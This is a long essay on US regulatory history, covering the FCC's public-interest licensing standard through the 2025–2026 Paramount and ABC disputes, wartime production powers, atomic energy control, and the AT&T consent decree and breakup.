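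## A commission told to serve the public interest: American broadcasting (1927 to 2026)

Two years before Brandeis wrote that opinion, Congress had made the public interest its main instruction to a new radio commission. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out. A 1912 law made a cabinet secretary responsible for licensing stations, but the courts held that he could not limit their power or hours, and by the mid-1920s many broadcasters were changing frequency and raising their power as they pleased. The Radio Act of 1927 created a Federal Radio Commission to assign frequencies, and the Communications Act of 1934 passed the job to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which also regulates telephones. Both Acts required the commissioners to license stations that would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Congress left the phrase undefined,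 according to *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a study by GAO, Congress's auditor.

Congress chose not to treat stations as common carriers. A station could turn away a speaker or an advertiser, and no official capped its advertising rates. The owner had a vaguer duty to act as a trustee for the local community, in exchange for free use of a channel that remained public property. Applicants had to waive any claim to a frequency based on having used it before.

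### What an owner has to ask for

A broadcaster needs the FCC's permission to start a station, keep it when the licence expires, or sell it. Licences lasted at most three years until the 1980s and now last up to eight. In the 1970s renewal was mostly paperwork. FCC staff checked for legal bars, such as a foreign director, and asked questions if an AM radio station planned to give less than 8% of its time to news and other non-entertainment programmes. Opponents could file a petition to deny the renewal. If a serious dispute remained, the commissioners could order a hearing much like a trial, in which the owner normally had to prove that renewal would serve the public. Press reports in 1975 put the cost of defending a licence at $100,000 to $1.5m. The FCC can also revoke a licence before it expires, but then the FCC has to prove that revocation is justified.

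The same test applies to sales and mergers, as the FCC (2026) reminded broadcasters in a May notice. The parties must show that the transfer serves the public interest, and the Act sets no deadline for the FCC to decide.

The Act also forbids the FCC to censor. Commissioners therefore have to judge whether a station serves its public, which depends largely on its programmes, without dictating those programmes. The trade paper Variety was already calling the standard a "vague test" in its 1940 radio directory, and reported that the FCC believed it could refuse to renew a station's licence over programmes that failed the test.

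### Why the courts allowed it

*Munn* had left judges to decide which businesses were affected with a public interest, and by the 1920s the Supreme Court was defining that category narrowly. It struck down limits on theatre ticket prices and employment agency fees. *Nebbia v. New York* (1934) ended that approach. New York had fixed the price of milk at nine cents a quart to rescue dairy farmers during the Depression. Leo Nebbia, a Rochester grocer, sold two quarts and a five-cent loaf of bread together for 18 cents, and the state prosecuted him. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Roberts wrote that there was no closed class of businesses affected with a public interest. A state could regulate any business, including its prices, if the rule was not arbitrary and had a real connection to a proper purpose. The reasoning in *Munn* now reached every trade, as Justice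 Field had warned in that case.

A year later the Court set a limit on how Congress could use this freedom. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let trade groups draft "codes of fair competition" for their industries, which became law when the President approved them. The government prosecuted the Schechter brothers, Brooklyn poultry dealers, for breaking the live poultry code. In *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935) a unanimous Court threw out the convictions, partly because Congress had given the President almost unlimited discretion to make law for the whole economy. Justice Cardozo called the arrangement "delegation running riot". Chief Justice Hughes said the radio law was different because it covered one industry with a limited number of frequencies and left the decisions to a commission.

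The Court tested the radio standard directly in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943). In 1938 stations affiliated with the national networks had more than 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power. Their contracts commonly barred them from carrying another network's programmes and let their own network claim their best hours. The FCC did not license networks, so in 1941 it announced that it would refuse licences to stations that signed such contracts. It also protected a station's right to reject a network programme and adopted a rule against one company running two networks.

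The networks sued and lost by five votes to two. Justice Frankfurter rejected their claim that the FCC was only a traffic officer for the airwaves. He reasoned that somebody also had to decide who would use them, and that the public-interest standard was "as concrete as the complicated factors for judgment" in such a field allowed. But he added that the case would be "wholly different" if the FCC chose among applicants by their political, economic or social views. NBC sold one of its two networks that year, and it became ABC.

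These rules restrained the networks and were clear enough for a manager to know fairly precisely which contracts to avoid. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, interprets the decision as support for such structural rules on ownership and contracts, but not for punishing a broadcaster's viewpoint.

### How often a station lost its licence

The FCC seldom used its strongest sanction, taking away a station's licence. By GAO's count, it revoked 31 commercial licences and refused to renew 77 between 1934 and 1979. In the fiscal years 1975 to 1977 it reviewed about 3,000 renewals a year and refused 23 in total, or roughly one in 390. It gave 36 stations a shortened licence and fined 360. GAO found that owners lost licences only for egregious misconduct, so the risk was even lower for a station that merely served its community poorly. Nicholas Johnson, an FCC commissioner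 from 1966 to 1973, dissented throughout his term from what he called the automatic renewal of substandard stations. He attached a long report on the stations' programming to his last renewal dissent, *In Re Renewals of Broadcast Licenses for Arkansas* (Johnson, 1973).

WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, shows how much it took to lose a licence. Nearly 45% of the people in its main service area were Black, but the station promoted segregation and gave almost no airtime to people who opposed it. In 1964 the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination, and local Black residents petitioned against renewal. The FCC refused to let them take part, because it heard only from people who could show signal interference or economic injury, which in practice meant other broadcasters. It renewed the licence for a year without a hearing.

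In March 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that responsible representatives of the audience had a right to contest a renewal. The FCC held a hearing in Jackson in May 1967. Its examiner concluded that renewing WLBT's licence would serve the public interest, and the commissioners agreed in their 1968 decision. The court reversed them again in 1969, complaining of a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee", and this time threw out the licence. A nonprofit group took over the station in 1971. The viewers had won, but only after seven years and two court rulings against the commission that was supposed to represent them. By then, researchers were developing general theories of why regulators side with the firms they oversee.

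The 1966 ruling gave the public a way to challenge license renewals. Petitions and objections against renewals rose from about three a year in the late 1960s to an average of 56 a year between 1970 and 1977. An official told GAO that about 90% of the alleged violations were dismissed or withdrawn without a formal hearing.

The FCC also rejected later complaints about commercial neglect. In 1998 it dismissed a challenge to four Denver stations over news full of crime and disasters, saying that the city should debate the matter itself, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. It also rejected a newspaper's complaint accusing 18 Chicago stations of "hyper commercialism" and neglect of public affairs, according to TV Tech's *FCC rejects call for denial of 18 Chicago TV station licenses*. Two citizens' groups then complained that stations in Chicago and Milwaukee had barely covered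 state and local races in the last month of the 2004 campaign. TV Tech's *FCC Denies Second Petition Against License Renewals* explains that the groups submitted an analysis of the programming, but the FCC wanted evidence that the stations had exercised their judgement in bad faith. Bad faith is very hard to prove when an owner simply finds local news unprofitable.

There is good reason for this restraint, because officials who grade news programmes can also punish them. But it meant the standard did little about the most common way a commercial station might fail its public.

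### Why the permission matters more than the penalty

The standard could still influence a station without anyone losing a licence. The Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973), part of Richard Nixon's White House, told Congress that renewal was "the pressure point of the system". It argued that the threat of nonrenewal affects a station throughout the licence term, and that owners might try to protect their licences by broadcasting whatever the government seemed to want. Broadcasters were nervous because the FCC had recently taken Channel 5 in Boston from a newspaper company and given it to a rival. The proceedings had lasted 15 years and were complicated by the company's private contacts with an FCC chairman.

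In September 1972, Nixon said on one of his White House tapes that the *Washington Post* would have "damnable, damnable problems" getting its television licences renewed. Rival applicants soon challenged the licences of the company's two Florida stations, but the company kept both.

A rule could have the same effect on small stations. From 1967 a station that broadcast a personal attack had to notify the target within a week and offer time to reply, and could be fined up to $10,000. Many worried station managers wrote to Carl McIntire, a conservative preacher with a syndicated radio programme. One in Providence asked him to stop mentioning names. Another, in Pennsylvania, dropped the programme after nearly six years because the station's small staff could not handle the extra work. The FCC had not ordered either manager to act. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court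 upheld these rules, reasoning that frequencies were scarce and that the rights of viewers and listeners came before those of broadcasters.

Some citizens' groups also used this leverage, petitioning against a licence renewal and then withdrawing in return for promises. One broadcaster agreed to give up its joint ownership of a newspaper and a television station, a step the FCC favoured, and to fund scholarships for women in broadcasting. GAO said the FCC could not have imposed or enforced the promise of scholarships. Few stations signed such agreements, but of 24 managers who had, 14 told GAO that the agreement was definitely or probably necessary to avoid or settle a petition.

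An invented example shows why the standard is weak when a station's licence is at stake and strong when a company needs a merger approved. Suppose a station is worth $20m and has a one in 400 chance of losing its licence if it closes its newsroom. The expected loss is $50,000, far less than a newsroom costs, so a manager who cares only about money will close it. Now suppose a large company needs approval for a merger that will save it $600m a year. Each month of delay costs it $50m, even if approval is certain. The company will readily accept a condition that costs $1m a year, whether or not the FCC could lawfully have imposed it by rule. The FCC can get this concession just by being slow, without refusing the merger or winning a case, and because the standard is vague, it can nearly always find something more to consider.

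### Coase's objection and the marketplace approach

The economist Ronald Coase attacked the arrangement in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. He pointed out that nearly everything people want is scarce, including land, and that scarcity alone does not mean officials should choose who gets it. He blamed the chaos of the 1920s on a lack of property rights. If the government defined rights to frequencies and sold them, he argued, the users who valued them most would buy them, and courts could deal with interference as they deal with trespass. He thought the public-interest phrase had no definite meaning and that the FCC's inconsistent decisions had stopped it from acquiring one. He also observed that Americans would never let a federal commission choose who could publish a newspaper in each town.

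Coase was right that a market could allocate frequencies. An auction that ended in 2017 moved television frequencies to wireless broadband. By the FCC's figures, it raised $19.8bn, of which $10.05bn went to the broadcasters who gave up the frequencies. Those broadcasters, or earlier owners of their stations, had received the frequencies free. But Coase's system would not have helped Black viewers in Jackson, because an owner who had bought WLBT's channel outright could have kept insulting nearly half his audience as long as it was profitable.

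Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan made chairman in 1981, moved the FCC part of the way towards Coase's position. He and his aide Daniel Brenner wrote in 1982 that "the public's interest, then, defines the public interest", meaning that a station serves the public by showing what people choose to watch. During the 1980s the FCC dropped its guidelines on the amount of news and advertising and stopped requiring stations to formally survey their communities' needs. In 1987 it abandoned the fairness doctrine, which had required stations to present conflicting views on controversial issues. In 1996 Congress extended licence terms to eight years and abolished the hearings in which a rival could compete for an existing station's channel. The FCC must now renew a licence if the station has served the public interest, has committed no serious violations and shows no pattern of abuse.

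But Congress left the public-interest phrase in the Act. Fowler and his successors had removed most of the specific duties that gave the phrase some meaning, but the FCC kept its power over license renewals and station sales. Stations had fewer ways to know whether they had complied, which mattered little while chairmen were reluctant to use that power.

### Brendan Carr and the Paramount merger

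Brendan Carr became FCC chairman in January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and set out to revive the public-interest standard. The FCC soon reopened a complaint that CBS had distorted the news by editing an interview with Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024. According to Duke Law's *Why the FCC is reviving the news distortion rule* (2025), the FCC had not invoked its rule against news distortion in more than 30 years.

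Paramount, which owned CBS, needed the FCC's approval for its $8bn merger with Skydance Media because the deal would transfer CBS's station licences. In early July 2025 Paramount paid $16m to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the same interview. Carr said the lawsuit had nothing to do with the FCC's review. Later that month the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one. Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS, to offer a range of viewpoints, and to have no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Carr made similar demands of other companies with deals before the FCC, including Verizon, as TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* reports.

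Such conditions are hard to challenge in court because the company that could sue has agreed to them and wants its merger approved. The FCC probably could not have ordered every television network to appoint an ombudsman for bias, given the ban on censorship.

### The ABC licences

In September 2025 Jimmy Kimmel, host of a late-night comedy show on ABC, commented on the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Carr said on a podcast that companies could act on Kimmel or "there is going to be additional work for the FCC ahead" (quoted in ABC's later complaint to a federal court, ABC 2026). Nexstar, which owned many ABC affiliates and needed the FCC's approval to buy a rival, said it would not show the programme. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back within a week.

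On April 23, 2026, Kimmel joked about the President and his wife. On April 27 they called for ABC to fire him. The next day the FCC ordered all eight stations that ABC owns to apply for renewal within thirty days, although their licences expire between 2028 and 2031. Before that week, the FCC had last demanded an early renewal in 1972, when it suspected a Mississippi radio company of misleading it.

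Carr's defence begins with the bargain of 1927. He told Fox Business that broadcasters get free access to airwaves worth billions of dollars and "in exchange, you have to operate in the public interest" (quoted in Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). Newspapers and cable channels have made no such bargain. The FCC defended the order itself in *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss* (2026), arguing that it was investigating possible employment discrimination at Disney, ABC's parent. It said that Disney's answers were still inadequate after a year, and that an old rule allows it to call for early renewal as part of an investigation. It also said that Carr had an open mind and that the stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime.

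The defence has some legal support, since the courts have held for decades that the FCC may consider a station's programmes when it renews a licence, and the WLBT case depended on that. The argument about free airwaves is weaker than it sounds, because much of the public's gift went to earlier owners when they sold their stations. GAO noted in 1979 that buyers paid far more for stations than their physical assets were worth because they were confident of renewal.

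A group of former FCC chairs and officials from both parties disputed the official reason for the order. In *Opposition of Former Chairs, Commissioners, Chiefs of Staff, General Counsels*, their lawyers Goodman, Lopez and colleagues (2026) pointed out that the renewal form does not ask about employment, and that the FCC complained about Disney's answers only after issuing the order. In the 1972 case that supporters of the order cited as a precedent, the FCC had expressly declined to consider claims of employment discrimination. The advocacy group Free Press added that Sinclair, another broadcaster, had recently paid $100,000 to settle a federal race discrimination case without any threat to its licences.

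In *WABC TV Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal*, ABC's New York station objected that the FCC had never said whether or when DEI practices broke its rules, and that nobody can comply with a standard that is "defined nowhere". According to the Free Speech Center's *Five questions*, Carr warned in 2026 that broadcasters running "hoaxes and news distortions" about the war in Iran could "correct course before their license renewals come up". R Street, a free-market think tank, replied in *It's Time for Congress To End the FCC's Escalating War* that he had reduced the public interest to a "loyalty test".

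Both opponents and supporters of ABC's stations used the right that viewers won in the WLBT case. Two conservative groups petitioned the FCC to deny the stations' license renewals because of ABC's alleged bias, while the stations received more than 140,000 comments in support (Patton, 2026, *ABC Calls on FCC to Dismiss Early Renewal License Review*).

ABC and Disney sued in August 2026. On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early review of ABC's licences, ruling that ABC would probably succeed in showing that the agency had retaliated against it for protected speech. "This is not a close case," she wrote. She found that the possible loss of a licence was enough to silence "a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" (Reason, *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses*, 2026). Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency a "paper tiger" whose threats collapse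 when somebody fights them (Commander, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*, 2026).

But someone has to be willing to sue. Disney could afford to, and it was defending licences it already held, whereas Paramount wanted approval for a merger that a lawsuit would have delayed. Kunzelman and Bedayn's *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* reports that AliKhan also refused ABC's request for a broader order against formal or informal threats, because ABC had not specified what future threats it meant. Her injunction is preliminary, and the FCC says it expects to win the case. Two days after the ruling, Carr told CNBC that the judge had the facts and the law wrong and that the FCC had "remedies that we can continue to move forward on", according to DailyFoxNews' *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr Plans Continued Legal Action Against ABC* (2026). ABC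 will have to ask the FCC to renew the first of the eight licences when it expires in 2028, whatever happens in court.

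## Control in the name of the nation: war production, atomic energy and the Bell System (1940 to 1984)

The FCC has leverage over broadcasters because they need its permission to broadcast. In wartime the government also needs things that only companies can make, and it may not be able to wait until they agree to sell. From 1940 the United States tried three ways of making powerful firms serve a national purpose. It made manufacturers fill military orders first. It kept atomic energy as a public monopoly and later licensed private companies to use it. And it let the Bell System keep its telephone monopoly in return for reliable service, military research and eventually access to its patents.

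### Orders that a company may not refuse

In September 1940, fifteen months before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress let the President place compulsory orders with manufacturers. If a company refused, the government could take over its plant, and the managers responsible risked three years in prison. From January 1942 a War Production Board decided whose orders came first, and within weeks the carmakers stopped building civilian cars.

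Most of these powers had lapsed by the time the Korean War began in June 1950. Congress replaced them that September with the Defense Production Act, which Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, call "a broad set of authorities to influence domestic industry". According to Congressional Research Service testimony (2024), the original Act covered priorities, requisitioning, new productive capacity, prices and wages, labour disputes and credit. The powers over prices, wages and labour disputes lapsed in April 1953, and those over requisitioning and credit lapsed that June. That left mainly the powers to set priorities and to pay for new production.

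In a hypothetical case, a steel mill has already sold all 1,000 tons of the plate it can roll in June to a builder of office towers and a boiler maker. A naval shipyard then places a priority order for 300 tons, marked with a government rating. The mill must accept the order and deliver it first, even if the other customers get their plate late. It may not charge the shipyard more than it would charge an ordinary customer. If the mill needs a furnace part to fill the order, it passes the rating on to its own supplier, which must then put the mill first. The builder cannot claim damages for the delay, because the Act protects companies that obey. A manager who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

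The mill loses control of its order book but hardly any profit, and the builder bears most of the cost. The order is also unusually clear for a national-interest standard, because it states what to deliver, how much and when.

Regulations under the Act let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not normally supply, or from a buyer who rejects its regular terms of sale. The statute itself is broader and lets the President require anyone he finds capable of doing the work to accept an order. It is less clear how far he could go in dictating a new product or new terms, and the question came up again in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI developer Anthropic.

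This power suits physical goods. A ton of steel plate used in a destroyer cannot also be used in an office tower, so it matters which buyer is served first. A company that sells copies of a program doesn't have to make buyers queue for them, although it may have a queue for the machines that run the program.

Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than 50 times, according to *The Defense Production Act*, a page by ASPR, the health department's emergency office. It has also widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to cover emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used the Act for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, the Congressional Research Service notes. Because most of the Act expires unless renewed, Congress has regular chances to withdraw the powers it grants. But each time Congress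 widens the definition, companies are less able to predict when they will receive an order.

### The steel seizure

President Truman went beyond the Act in 1952. The steelworkers' union wanted higher wages, and the steel companies refused to pay them unless the government's price controllers allowed a large increase in the price of steel. A federal board recommended a raise, the companies rejected it, and the union called a strike for April 9. On April 8 Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, saying that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea. The companies' presidents continued to run the mills, now on behalf of the United States, and the companies sued.

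In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, decided on June 2, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Black wrote that a President's power to seize property must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. The Defense Production Act still contained a procedure for requisitioning property, but the government had not used it, calling it "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Under a 1947 labour law, Truman could also have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days. When Congress wrote that law, it rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures.

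Justice Jackson's separate opinion became the more influential. He reasoned that a President's power is strongest when Congress has authorised his actions, uncertain when Congress has not spoken, and weakest when he defies its wishes. He put the steel seizure in the last group. Chief Justice Vinson replied in dissent that Congress had voted for a military build-up that required steel, so the President was carrying out its laws.

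The union struck for 53 days after the owners got their mills back, and the companies came out of the strike with a price rise of $5.20 a ton. They had defeated a national-interest claim in the middle of a war, but the decision restrains only a President acting without Congress's authority. Congress could still have authorised the seizure, and a President who issues a priority order under the 1950 Act is using a power Congress gave him.

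### Atomic energy as public property

Congress went much further with atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of the country's fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could produce it. Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making this material or for atomic weapons. Data on these subjects were secret from the moment a scientist produced them, even in a private laboratory, and passing them to an enemy could be punished by death.

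The Act named some public-interest aims, including a higher standard of living and free competition in private enterprise, but it put them below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

The Commission owned the plants but hired private organisations to run most of them. During the war the chemical company DuPont had built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946, Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. This resembled Croly's plan for railroads and city services, under which private companies would manage publicly owned plant. But Croly's operators would have earned their income from customers, whereas the Commission paid its contractors' costs and relied on them for much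 of its technical knowledge.

Secrecy made it very hard for anyone else to check on either party. In December 1949 the operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air as part of a military experiment, and people who lived downwind did not find out until 1986.

By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. A new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The Commission had to refuse a licence if it thought granting one would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. No foreign-controlled company could hold one. If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could take back the fuel and run the plant itself. Some later proposals to license AI developers borrow from this scheme.

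The Commission largely decided for itself what the security test meant. When a Florida utility applied to build two reactors near Miami, a local man named Paul Siegel argued that they should be able to survive an attack from Cuba. The Commission refused to consider the point. A federal appeals court upheld that refusal in 1968, noting that Congress had given the agency almost unique freedom to choose how to pursue its goals. The court read the test as mainly about keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands and having enough material for the armed forces.

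### Promoter and policeman

Congress had also told the Commission to encourage the industry it licensed. In 1956 a group led by Detroit Edison wanted to build an experimental breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it burns, about 30 miles from Detroit. The Commission's safety advisers reported that there was not yet enough evidence that the reactor could run without endangering the public. The Commission withheld their report and issued a construction permit that August.

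The car workers' union and two others sued. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld the permit, seven to two, because the Commission would still have to make a firm finding of safety before the plant could operate. Justice Douglas called this "a light-hearted approach" to a deadly process. He doubted that officials would turn down a finished plant after its owners had spent millions on it. The Commission did license the plant. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

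Congress was promoting the industry too. In 1957 a study for the Commission estimated that the worst conceivable reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7bn of damage to property. That year Congress capped total compensation for an accident at $560m, most of which the government would pay. The cap kept private companies in the business, but it moved most of the risk of a catastrophe from them to the people living near their reactors.

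In October 1974 Congress abolished the Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and a separate agency took over research and weapons production. This removed the conflict from the statute, but many of the same officials stayed in their jobs. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulators.

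Control of atomic energy depended heavily on control of physical material. Uranium had to be mined, and in the 1940s enriching it took some of the largest factories in the world, all owned by the government. Inspectors can weigh nuclear fuel, and reactors have fixed locations. The government was much less successful at controlling knowledge. Spies at Los Alamos passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, three years after Congress had made disclosure a capital crime.

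### The telephone company and the Defense Department

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) stayed private. It headed the Bell System, which in 1956 controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Its local companies bought equipment designed by its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and made by its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. Federal and state regulators treated AT&T as a common carrier and a natural monopoly. They supervised its rates, expected it to extend service widely, and mostly left the monopoly alone.

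Regulators sometimes defended AT&T's control over the telephone system. A small company sold the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing calls. AT&T forbade customers to attach anything it had not supplied, and the FCC sided with AT&T in 1955. A court overruled the FCC the next year, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

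Military work gave AT&T a more powerful protector. Bell Laboratories had helped develop Allied radar and worked on about a thousand other wartime projects. History of Computer Communications recounts that AT&T later built missiles and won a large contract for SAGE, a computerised air-defence network. Time reported that SAGE was worthless without communications lines, which the Air Force had neither the people nor the equipment to install.

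In January 1949 the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. In May Truman asked AT&T to take over Sandia, the laboratory that engineered nuclear weapons, calling the job "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T's president agreed, but pointed out that another part of the government was suing to break up the organisation that made his company suitable.

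The Defense Department helped AT&T for the next several years. With its support, AT&T got the lawsuit frozen in early 1952 because of the Korean War. After Eisenhower took office, Attorney General Herbert Brownell invited AT&T to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury". Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to Brownell that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". In June 1954 AT&T listed the terms it would accept, and the Justice Department settled on much the same terms.

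Under the consent decree of January 24, 1956, AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge, except to RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, because they already exchanged patents with it. It also had to license future patents at reasonable royalties and stay out of any business except regulated communications. The trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting noted that AT&T would sell Westrex, a maker of film sound equipment with sales of $16m a year. AT&T, which was worth $14bn, kept Western Electric.

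Investors seem to have thought the settlement was lenient. AT&T's shares rose about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, when the settlement talks became serious, and hardly moved when the decree came out. A House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that the decree was "devoid of merit" as a way of enforcing the antitrust laws. A national-interest standard had protected a monopoly from a public-interest standard. The Defense Department had a real interest in Bell Laboratories, but the lawsuit was about who could sell telephones, and nobody had shown that competition in telephones would stop the laboratory from designing radar.

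### Who used the free patents

The decree nevertheless had a large unintended effect. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that it produced a lasting rise in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the paper (2017) describes the research design in detail.

The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. About 42% were most useful for telephones and telegraphs, and the rest covered fields such as audio equipment, measuring instruments and computers. An inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it, even though the patent was now free to use. The researchers could therefore count citations by other companies to measure how much new work built on Bell's patents.

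A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because patents attract fewer citations as they age. The researchers took Bell patents published before 1949, when the lawsuit began. They matched each one with other companies' patents from the same year and the same technology class that had received the same number of citations by then. This gave them 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 matched ones. The two groups attracted citations at nearly the same rate until 1954, and then drew apart. These averages follow from the published estimates:

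| Citations by other companies, per patent per year | 1949 to 1954 | 1955 to 1960 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell patents | 0.179 | 0.135 | −0.044 |
| Matched patents | 0.183 | 0.119 | −0.064 |

Citations to both groups of patents fell, but those to Bell's fell by 0.020 less per patent per year. Without the decree, Bell's patents would have received an average of about 0.115 citations a year each, so the decree increased citations by 17%, or roughly 1,000 over six years across all the opened patents. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) gives the published study's estimate of the value of the additional patents, up to $5.8bn. This is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

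Newcomers benefited most. Watzinger and colleagues classed an inventor or company as young and small if it had filed its first patent less than ten years earlier and had held fewer than ten patents before 1949. This group's citations of Bell patents rose by 32%, against about 6% for everyone else. The group had previously made only a third of the citations, but it accounted for about 70% of the total increase. Young companies, excluding individual inventors, accounted for half the increase.

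Before the decree, Bell charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sales price, with lower rates for companies that could offer their own patents in exchange, which new companies usually couldn't. Woodrow Wilson had wanted the owners of essential raw materials to sell them to everyone on the same terms, and the decree did something similar for technology. It gave engineers with ideas but no patents a better chance to advance.

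The data do not fit a general boom in Bell's fields, because the three companies that the decree left out, and a fourth that already shared patents with Bell, did not start citing Bell's patents more. The increase in citations did not come from engineers who had left Bell either, since they and their co-inventors cited Bell's patents less than before. Citations are still an imperfect measure of invention, partly because patent examiners add some of them.

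The history of the transistor, which Bell's scientists invented in 1947, suggests that open access may matter more than eliminating royalties. With the lawsuit pending, Bell began licensing the transistor in 1952 to any company that paid a $25,000 advance on royalties, and about 30 companies signed up. Starting in 1953, citations of the related patents rose by roughly half, but they did not jump again when the royalties ended in 1956. The researchers warn against taking the size of this estimate at face value, because such an important invention might have spread widely anyway.

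Bell kept inventing. Its patents grew almost as fast as those of comparable companies, and the staff of Bell Laboratories rose from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. But the case was unusually painless because rate-of-return regulation protected Bell's income and gave it little reason to cut research. A company without that protection might react differently.

Young companies gained almost nothing in telecommunications equipment, the market that the lawsuit was about. Any number of them could now copy Bell's designs, but most American homes had only one set of telephone wires, and Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. Stanley Barnes, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, had said in 1954 that licensing would be "only good window dressing" in this market.

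### Breaking up the Bell System

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, accusing it of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and other manufacturers' equipment to its local lines. By the 1981 trial, the suit was the largest antitrust case the country had seen, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*.

The Defense Department opposed breaking up AT&T, as it had in the 1950s, and produced a study arguing that national security required a single regulated monopoly. *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (Greene, 1981), the trial judge's ruling on whether AT&T could use the study as evidence, describes how officials prepared it. They took nearly all the technical content from AT&T, and nobody with the necessary skills checked it. AT&T was the only private company allowed to comment on the draft, and it received the finished study about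 a week before the Justice Department, which was representing the government in the case.

Judge Greene found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct, but he criticised the officials for helping a company that the government was suing. He admitted the study because the Defense Department had held the same opinion since at least 1956, but gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. When a ministry depends on one supplier, it may also rely on that supplier for information about whether the dependence is necessary.

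The military had reason to worry about the break-up of AT&T. George Bolling, an Army colonel who managed defence communications, wrote in *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (1983) that it would remove the only private organisation able to guarantee service from one end of the network to the other. The armed forces would have to do more planning and coordination themselves, at considerable cost. But the book's foreword suggested that a competitive market might eventually give them better communications.

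This time William Baxter, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and others in the Reagan administration, and said he would litigate "to the eyeballs". AT&T settled in January 1982. It gave up its 22 local companies, about two-thirds of its assets, and won the right to enter businesses such as computers, which the 1956 decree had closed to it (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *AT&T Breakup*). The local companies became seven regional companies on January 1, 1984, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Restructuring the U.S. Domestic Telephone Industry* (1984). They had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms and could not make equipment.

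The settlement changed who could sell equipment to the Bell companies, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in closely related ones where it had not. After the settlement, patents in Bell's fields rose 19% more than in the others, a difference of about 1,065 patents a year. The margin of error is wide, putting the difference anywhere from 7% to 31%.

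Bell's successor companies filed about 24% fewer patents than an intact Bell would have, according to an estimate based on the records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric. But they produced about 16 more heavily cited patents a year. At least up to 1990, Bell Laboratories remained a source of important inventions, despite fears that the break-up would ruin it.

The gains went to different firms than in 1956. Firms that already held patents produced 63% of the increase, and firms with no patenting record produced the rest. Many experienced companies had evidently been waiting for a customer. Bell had also held back some of its own inventions. Its engineers built an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it off the market because they feared people would make fewer calls (Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T*).

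Other changes in telephone regulation came at about the same time, but the researchers still found the effect after testing for their influence. AT&T could be split cleanly because the bottleneck was a physical network that a court could separate from the factories and the long-distance lines. By then the FCC had spent decades trying to open the same markets by regulating AT&T's conduct.

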